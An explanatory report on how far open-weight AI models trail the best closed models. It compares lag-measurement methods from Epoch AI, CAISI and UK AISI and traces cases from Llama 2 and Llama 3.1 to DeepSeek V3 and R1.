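# How Far Open-Weight AI Models Trail the Best Closed Models

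## What does it mean for an open-weight model to be months behind?

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and, increasingly, other kinds of output. Nearly everything it can do depends on a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. The developer sets these during training, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on an enormous body of text. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, counts 685 billion weights in DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. After training, anyone who has the weights and a large enough computer can run the model without the developer's help.

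An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through the developer's services, such as the ChatGPT website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers. The most capable models have generally been closed. Open-weight models reach about the same capabilities some time later, and people who follow the field express the delay in months. An open-weight model that is four months behind can do roughly what the best closed models could do four months ago.

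### What publishing the weights changes

In early November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The instructions on the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, amount to three commands, which install a free program for serving models, start it with the Kimi weights, and send it a question.

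Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing each weight to four bits reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, but a home computer still has almost no chance of running the model, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. For the largest models, "anyone can run it" therefore means any organisation with powerful enough hardware or the money to rent it. Smaller open-weight models fit on a consumer graphics card but take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the research organisation's findings on the subject, includes an August 2025 estimate that these smaller models match the best models within a year or less.

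The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, lists what users gain from published weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They can host the model privately, so that no data goes back to its maker, and they can adapt it to a particular task and pay only for computing. They can also rely on the model staying the same, since the provider can't alter or withdraw it. The same properties end the developer's control over the model. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards, but it permanently loses those options once copies are in circulation. This is why the length of the delay matters to people who worry about misuse.

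By contrast, OpenAI controlled who could use o1-preview, a closed model, and how much. OpenAI (2024) released it in ChatGPT and through its API on 12 September 2024, and five days later set the limit at 50 queries a week. At first, only users whom the company trusted had API access, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Developers of closed models still have this kind of control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sets the price, users cannot switch off the model's reasoning step, and the company has promised not to retire the model before November 2027. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that it has verified.

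"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source" because the weights come without what is needed to rebuild them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences also differ. DeepSeek lets anyone use R1 commercially and train new models on its output, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

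### The closed frontier, the lag and the score gap

The closed frontier is the group of most capable closed models available to the public on a given date. At the start of December 2026 it included Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, all released in the previous month. Which of them is best depends on the task. On Arena, a platform where users vote between answers without knowing which models wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking in late November and Claude Fable 5.2 led the web development ranking, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). This definition excludes Mythos 5.2, which the public cannot use, and any model that a company is still testing in private.

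Two quantities describe how far open-weight models trail this frontier. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. Both depend on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models.

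The standard example is the lag between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first two models trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, which worked in a similar way and matched o1-preview on several benchmarks, on 20 January 2025. The lag was therefore 130 days, or about 4.3 months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer and language model researcher who tracks such delays, also puts it at 130 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

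By January, however, o1-preview was no longer OpenAI's best model, since the full version of o1 had come out on 17 December. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI fits to each model's results on many benchmarks. o1-preview has a score of 134 in Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, and the original R1 has 139 in Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*. Epoch AI gives o1 about 143, in a slightly different edition of the index. By this measure, R1 was ahead of o1-preview on the day of its release but about four points behind o1, which was then the closed frontier. That four-point difference is the score gap.

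The evidence for a lag of 4.3 months is mixed. On SimpleBench, a test of conceptual reasoning, o1-preview scored 42% and R1 only 31%. DeepSeek's revised R1, released on 28 May 2025, more than eight months after o1-preview, still reached only 41%. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve by writing code. On the ECI, by contrast, R1 scored higher than o1-preview, so a lag computed from that score alone would be shorter than 4.3 months. Any measured lag depends on the test or mixture of tests used and on the method of calculation.

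Tests produce scores, but the gap is expressed in months mainly because points on different scales can't be compared. A gap in points also means little to a reader who doesn't know the scale. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's tracker listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on one Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 31 points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the same Kimi model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index from the same company.

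Months have a weakness of their own, which is that they depend on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. If progress were smooth, a score gap of seven points would take six months to cover at the faster pace and fourteen at the slower one. The lag could therefore fall by more than half while the score gap stayed exactly where it was. (Progress is not smooth, of course. New models arrive in jumps, and a single release can change either figure overnight.)

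### Who publishes weights, and who leads

Until around the start of 2025, almost all the open-weight models that people argued about were Llama models from the American company Meta. In February 2026, Lambert wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that all the open models under discussion over the previous twelve months had come from China. The four Chinese developers that matter most here are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. OpenAI also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but it is considerably weaker than OpenAI's closed models.

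Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026 by most general measures. When Moonshot launched it on 23 October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the top open-weight model as soon as its weights came out. Moonshot released the weights twelve days later, and this report counts the model as closed until then. It now has the highest score of any open-weight model on Raschka's tracker. It also ranked first among open-weight models, and thirteenth overall, on Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave models long tasks. But in Arena's general ranking in late November, its predecessor, Kimi K3, was five places higher, though the difference in score was within the margin of error.

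### The open lag and the Chinese lag

How far open-weight models trail is a different question from how far Chinese models trail, though the two are easy to confuse because the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. The open lag concerns models whose weights are public, whoever made them, while the Chinese lag concerns models from Chinese developers, whether or not the weights are public. The table names open and closed models from both Chinese and non-Chinese developers.

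| | Chinese developer | American or European developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4, Mistral Large 4 |
| **Closed** | Qwen3-Max, Qwen4-Max | o1-preview, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon |

Alibaba is the clearest example of a developer that releases both open and closed models. It publishes the weights of many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max behind its API in 2025 and did the same with Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Counting such closed models can considerably change how far behind Chinese developers appear. In Arena's web-development ranking for late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,822 points. Qwen4-Max, the top Chinese model, was 70 points behind at 1,752, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese model with public weights, was 139 behind at 1,683. Arena measures user preference, which is not quite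 the same as ability. The newest models' scores still have a margin of error of about 15 points, but these gaps are too large to be noise.

On other measures, the best Chinese model is also the best open-weight model, so Chinese models and open-weight models have the same lag. In the table Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, while the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, a few weeks older, scored 149.1.

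The open lag and the Chinese lag can also be unrelated. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the open lag was largely the gap between one American company and other American companies, so it didn't measure how far behind China was. The same would be true if an American or European developer retook the open-weight lead. The Chinese lag is the right measure for comparing Chinese laboratories with American ones, and it should include the closed Qwen models. Those models should be left out of the open lag, which is used to estimate when a capability will become available to anyone, outside its developer's control.

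### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about how long the open lag is. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 models is four months on the ECI, while its October 2026 estimate for hacking skills alone is six to seven months. Some other measurements are shorter than both, and some are longer.

The other question is whether the lag has shrunk. Epoch AI says in the introduction to its collection of findings that open models are getting closer to the most capable proprietary ones, but its estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. In a comparison that covers only hacking skills, UK AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for the models it tested in 2026.

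## How is a lag in months calculated?

Turning scores into a lag in months requires a rule for deciding when an open-weight model has matched a closed one. Estimates disagree partly because researchers use different rules, which can give lags that differ by several months on the same scores.

### Timing how long models take to pass a score

In the simplest method, a researcher chooses a set of score levels on a benchmark, for example every five percentage points, and records the dates on which the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each level. The lag for a level is the time between the two dates. The researcher can repeat this on other benchmarks, then average the lags or plot them over time.

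On the reasoning test SimpleBench, for example, o1-preview passed the 40% level on 12 September 2024 with a score of 42%. R1 scored 31%, and DeepSeek's revised R1 passed 40% on 28 May 2025 with a score of 41%. If these were the first closed and open-weight models to pass 40%, the lag at that level was 258 days, or 8.5 months. The lag at the 30% level is 4.3 months because the original R1 passed it, or longer if some closed model passed 30% before o1-preview did.

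The lag therefore depends a good deal on where the researcher draws the line. The ECI, treated as a single benchmark, is a more extreme example. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the first closed model above 140 was o1, released on 17 December 2024. R1 came out 34 days later and scored 139.86. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B also fell short in April 2025. The revised R1 then passed the line with 142.19, so the lag at 140 is 162 days, but a slightly lower line would have given 34. The margin of error on the original R1's score runs from about 137 to 145, so its 0.14-point shortfall isn't meaningful.

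One remedy is to drop the fixed levels and start from the open-weight model's own score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a small public tracker, does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For an open-weight model with score S and release date D, the lag is D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached S. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 when it came out in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, so the lag is 3.4 months. The method is much less useful for the early years because the index uses tests that are hard for today's models. The models of 2023 all score low on it, and their order is noisy.

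Both versions also assume that somebody tested every important model, which is rarely true. The lag comes out too short if nobody tested the closed model that would have passed a level first, and too long if the missing model is the first open-weight one to pass. A careful researcher checks each level and drops those where an untested model would probably have changed the answer. When one release passes several levels at once, the same pair of models should count only once. These rules are sensible, but they leave a lot to the researcher's judgement.

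### Epoch AI's daily comparison

The ECI deals with missing results by combining many benchmarks, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is larger when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty, so scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a smaller range of capability.

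A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI says the current version of the index uses 41 benchmarks. The formula determines only relative positions, because the whole scale could be shifted or stretched without changing any predicted score. Epoch AI's published tables keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

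The formula also treats capability as one number, which is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The ECI therefore measures a lag in a kind of average skill, and a developer that concentrates on coding could be closer to the frontier in coding than in other areas.

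Epoch AI converts scores to months by calculating a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It finds the best open-weight model released by that day, then the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it. The day's lag is the number of days since that date, and the headline figure is the average of these daily lags.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its ECI score in the May table is 151.6. The first closed model to match or exceed that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.45 on 18 November 2025. The previous best closed model, GPT-5 Pro, had 150.2. Kimi's lag is the 153 days between the two dates, or about five months.

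This calculation ignores uncertainty in the scores, which Epoch AI accounts for with a technique called the bootstrap. Epoch draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the original set, so that some results appear more than once and others drop out, then fits the whole index again. It repeats this many times, and the open-weight model has "caught up" if it beats the old record holder in at least 5% of the refits. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag would run only from 5 February 2026, when a stronger closed model appeared, and would be 74 days instead of 153.

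Epoch AI compares the two models within the same refit each time, which matters because a refit can move the entire scale. GPT-5 always has the same headline score, but its margin of error in the May table runs from 146.4 to 157.6. The upper limits for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro are both about 7.7 points above their scores. Most of the width of these margins probably comes from shifts that all the models share, which cancel out when two models are compared within one refit.

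The 5% rule is generous to open-weight models. A model that loses to an older closed model in 94 refits out of 100 still counts as having caught up with it. Epoch AI reports that its average lag would rise from four months to six if the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. The 5% rule also produces a shorter lag when the data are noisier, because an open-weight model with few benchmark results has an uncertain score and will more easily beat a stronger model in one refit out of twenty. The stricter rule can overstate the lag, because it treats a model that falls short by a meaningless fraction of a point the same as one that falls well short. Four months is roughly the lag behind the most recent closed model that the open one might plausibly equal, and six is closer to a best guess.

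Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, averaged the lag over ECI levels instead of days. It plotted the best open-weight score and the best overall score over time, and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each level. A difference that was not statistically significant also counted as a match here, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as catching up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. An average over levels leaves out any level that no open-weight model has reached yet, while an average over days includes the wait so far. This change of method may explain part of the increase from three months to four.

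### CAISI's model of individual tasks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, runs its own tests and works with individual tasks where Epoch AI works with whole benchmarks. Its approach comes from item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In CAISI's version the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Model i has a capability θ_i, task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

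p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

This is the one-parameter form of the theory, since each task has a difficulty but no slope. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. It also makes the gap between two models easy to interpret. A model's odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which is the same on every task. A gap in ECI scores doesn't convert to a single odds ratio, because the ECI's slope changes from one benchmark to the next.

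CAISI reports capability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds are 9/14, or 0.64 to 1, and it solves the task about 39% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate is about 7% on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and about 88% on one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time.

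A factor of 14 is larger than the benchmark scores alone would give, probably in large part because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, an odds ratio of only 4.5. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves half the tasks in a test 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If its odds of solving each task are 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, the two models would average 74.5% and 47%, an odds ratio of only 3.3.

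CAISI also has to decide how much each test should count. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it sorted the benchmarks into five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), then weighted the domains equally and the benchmarks equally within each domain. If the fit had used only the nine benchmarks in CAISI's results table, the one abstract reasoning test would have counted for a fifth of the total and each of the three mathematics tests for a fifteenth. The real shares differ because the full fit used sixteen benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points on the reasoning test and by three points or fewer on each mathematics test, so a different weighting would have changed its position.

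CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has no abstract reasoning test among its fifteen benchmarks, so its overall scores are not quite comparable with those for DeepSeek. Scores also depend on how the tests are run. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and found that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

CAISI calculates the lag from a chart of capability against release date. For each country, it uses least squares to fit a straight line through the models that were stronger than any earlier model from that country. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the lines start with o1, when leading models began to reason at length. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines. This is the Chinese lag as defined earlier, but it is close to the open lag whenever the best Chinese models have public weights. Because the lines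 are fitted to many releases, a single launch changes the result only a little. The method assumes that progress follows a straight line, so CAISI draws a 95% band around each one, and any straight line that leaves the band at any point fits poorly enough to reject.

Both government testing bodies also express the lag more simply, by naming the older closed model that an open-weight model resembles. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in mid-June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of about six months. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and like the older Opus 4.5 in longer simulated attacks, so it estimates a lag of four to seven months.

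### Dividing the score gap by the speed of the frontier

The score gap and the lag are two ways to measure the distance between the same pair of lines. Suppose the closed frontier rises by v points a year, and today it is G points above the best open-weight model. The frontier was at the open-weight model's present level at some time L in the past, and since then it has risen by v × L points. That rise is the whole of the gap, so G = v × L, and

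lag ≈ score gap ÷ speed of the frontier

On 20 April 2026, the best closed model on the ECI was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73, 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6. Dividing that gap by a round 15 points a year gives a lag of 0.41 years, or 4.9 months. Using the 14 points a year that Epoch AI fitted to the reasoning models gives 5.3 months. Both are close to the five months calculated from the release dates.

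The agreement is partly luck. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. That widened the gap to 7.75 points and raised the formula's estimate to 6.6 months at 14 points a year, while the lag by dates grew by only three days. In a later edition of the index, Epoch AI re-estimated Kimi K2.6 at 151.00 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.55. With those scores the formula gives 6.5 months for 20 April, and the lag by dates is still 153 days. The frontier moves in jumps, so the formula works well for long-run averages but badly for any particular week.

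The formula is still useful for checking other estimates. Epoch AI's average gap for early 2026 was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives 6.9 months, which is much closer to the stricter rule's six months than to the headline's four. Ho and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the leading developers. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the original scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so they conclude that the developers were probably a few months apart.

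Because the lag is the score gap divided by the frontier's pace, a faster frontier shortens the lag even when the score gap stays the same. If the lag stays constant while the frontier speeds up, open-weight developers have sped up by as much, and the score gap has grown. For example, a lag of five months is a gap of 2.5 points at 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning training, and 5.8 points at 14 points a year.

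### What to count

All of the calculations so far measure a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago closed models were at the level of the best open-weight model. A forward-looking lag measures how long open-weight models take to match a given closed model. The two can differ widely even on the same scores. In the May table, Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-5 (150.00, August 2025). It did so after 256 days, so the forward-looking lag for August 2025 was 8.4 months. The backward-looking lag on the day of Kimi K2.6's release was five months.

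The backward-looking lag is the score gap divided by how fast the closed frontier's score rose in the past, while the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by how fast open-weight models' scores will rise in the future. The forward-looking lag is the right one for estimating when today's best closed capabilities will be available to everyone, but nobody can measure it for the newest models. On 28 May 2026, 191 days after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, no open-weight model had matched its score. Leaving out such unfinished waits, or counting them as finished on the day of the analysis, makes recent forward-looking lags look shorter than they are.

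The length of a lag depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The later date is the relevant one for measuring when a capability spreads outside its developer's control. Two weeks is a small part of a lag of several months, but the gap between announcement and release can be much longer for closed models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. On the ECI, o3 was the first closed model to reach the level of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released on 25 July 2025. Alibaba's model was therefore 3.3 months behind counting from o3's release and 7.1 months behind counting from its announcement.

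Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short, because the leading companies do not always release their most capable models and the ECI covers only models with enough public results. The effect of leaving out such models depends on whether one measures a gap in scores or a lag in months. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 57%. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the score gap but does not change the backward-looking lag, because CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released before Mythos Preview appeared. The lag grows only if a company privately had a model at that level before anyone released one. If companies typically test their models in-house for two months before release, for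 example, a lag counted from the first private version is two months longer.

Luck also affects the dates. Suppose a model's true success rate on a 200-question benchmark is 38%. It will still score 40% or more about three times in ten. If testers run five closed models of this quality, the chance that at least one reaches 40% is above 80%, compared with about 30% for a single open-weight model of the same quality. Testers usually run closed models more often and in more versions (the May table lists GPT-5.2 at five different reasoning settings), so closed models tend to reach each level too early, which makes the measured lag too long. This bias is smaller for trend lines and for indexes that combine many benchmarks.

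Finally, a lag measured by dates grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The table below applies the simple rule, without the bootstrap, to the May 2026 scores.

| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | ECI | First closed model at or above that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 148.22 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 173 days |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 243 days |
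| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 153 days |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 191 days |

The lag reached 255 days on 19 April and fell to 153 the next day. GLM-5.1 did not shorten it, because its score was 0.06 points below GPT-5's. In the later edition of the index, GLM-5.1 scores 150.85, enough to pass both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its lag on 7 April drops from 243 days to 140. An average over every day of a period, such as Epoch AI's, includes both the high and low points of this cycle, while a lag quoted for the day of a launch that shortens it is a low point.

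## Did the lag shrink between GPT-4 and the end of 2025?

Estimates differ on how much the lag shrank between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2025, and on when it shrank. Some show no reduction at all. The common account is that open-weight models went from more than a year behind to only a few months behind, and the releases in that period support part of this.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

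Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, four months after GPT-4. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it the first open model to come near the frontier in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They ran four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art in 2023, covering school mathematics, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice exam questions. They scaled the scores so that the best result of the period was 100, then averaged the four tests. The largest Llama 2 scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and weaker OpenAI model than GPT-4, scored 75.7.

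Llama 2 had therefore not caught up with either OpenAI model, so its lag behind them cannot be measured. GPQA Diamond, a harder test of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices, is even less informative. Epoch AI measured 25% for Llama 2, the score expected from guessing, and 33% for GPT-4.

Over the next year open-weight models improved quickly. In April 2024 Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 38% on the same questions, above GPT-4 but below the 43% that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had reached the previous November. Llama 3.1 405B followed on 23 July 2024 with 51%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released two months earlier, scored 49%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month earlier, scored 56%. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o were roughly level.

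Others judged the match similarly at the time. Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model* described Meta's launch post as the first for an open model in which comparisons with closed frontier models looked fair. That October, the State of AI report, an annual survey by Nathan Benaich and collaborators, found that Llama 3.1 405B equalled or narrowly beat GPT-4o on some benchmarks, according to Fortune (2024).

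### Sixteen months behind, or 71 days

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Its researchers compared the benchmark scores and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. For example, Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag varied by test, from 6 months on GPQA Diamond to 20 months on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

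Raschka (2026) puts the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, only 71 days behind in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which applies item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. Like yaroslavvb, he counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score. He doesn't name that closed model, but 71 days before Llama's release on 23 July 2024 is 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

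Both figures can be correct. The forward-looking lag is 16 months, the time the public waited for an open-weight model to equal GPT-4. The backward-looking lag is 71 days, the age of GPT-4o when Llama 3.1 405B equalled it. The two lags usually differ by a few months, but here they differ by more than a year because the best closed models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year. The longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

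The scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025 show how little separated the candidates.

| Model | Release | ECI | Days before Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126 | 497 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 126.79 | 141 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.42 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 128.05 | – |

With a score one and a half points lower, Llama 3.1 405B would have matched Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4o, and its backward-looking lag would have been 141 days. Two and a half points lower, it would have matched only GPT-4, and the lag would have been the full 16 months. The ECI can't settle differences of that size. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122 in the same data, four points below the figure that Epoch AI uses for GPT-4 when it dates the catch-up. (The early versions of GPT-4 Turbo have no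 score at all, and one of them might belong between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.)

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate ignored differences that were not statistically significant, so it counted Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model in the world. By that estimate, the lag was zero for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

Raschka's chart starts in May 2024, the month of GPT-4o's release, so if his data start there too, 71 days is close to the longest lag his method could have returned for Llama 3.1 405B. The ECI scores also match these two models, so the starting date is less likely to explain the result. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the plateau in the closed frontier to OpenAI building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, not smarter. But the frontier stood still on only some tests. On GPQA Diamond, the best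 closed score rose from 33% for GPT-4 to 49% for GPT-4o, which is probably one reason Epoch AI measured a much shorter lag there than on MMLU.

The 16-month lag is the relevant figure for when a capability becomes available outside its developer's control. It falls to 14 months if DeepSeek-V2 had already matched GPT-4 in May 2024, as Epoch AI later counted it. The 71-day lag measures how strong a competitor Meta was in the summer of 2024.

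### DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The model lacked the long reasoning step that OpenAI had introduced in September. Estimates of its lag range from three and a half months to almost ten.

The shortest lag, 105 days, comes from the ECI, on which V3 scored 132.34. Until September, the best closed model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Then OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, raising the top closed score above 134. They were the first closed models to score higher than V3, which came out 105 days later. An open-weight model with any score between 130 and 134 would have been matched to the same date.

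Cloutier and colleagues match V3 with GPT-4o because the two models scored 94.1 and 95.5 on the study's four tests. GPT-4o was 227 days old when V3 came out, so V3's lag is about seven and a half months. The longest estimate is 9.8 months, from yaroslavvb's tracker, which pairs V3 with Claude 3 Opus. That is also the widest lag on the tracker's chart. The tracker applies the 2026 edition of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to old models, and that edition includes tests of long computer tasks that nobody used to compare models in 2024. V3 was probably weaker on such tasks than on the exam questions of its time.

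R1 came 25 days after V3. Before R1, the best downloadable model on Epoch AI's tests was Microsoft's Phi-4, which trailed o1 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. In its update of 7 February 2025, Epoch AI found R1 only two points behind the best model on those MATH problems, OpenAI's o3-mini, and concluded that the gap had shrunk significantly. But MATH was a poor test of the gap because the leading models were already close to the maximum score. OpenAI's o1-mini had solved 81% of those problems in September 2024.

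Estimates of R1's lag depend on the test at least as much as V3's do. R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's method and about a month behind on the ECI, where o1 was the first closed model to pass R1's score. R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for reasoning models, which include a high-school mathematics contest and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of obscure expert questions. DeepSeek's revised R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview was released.

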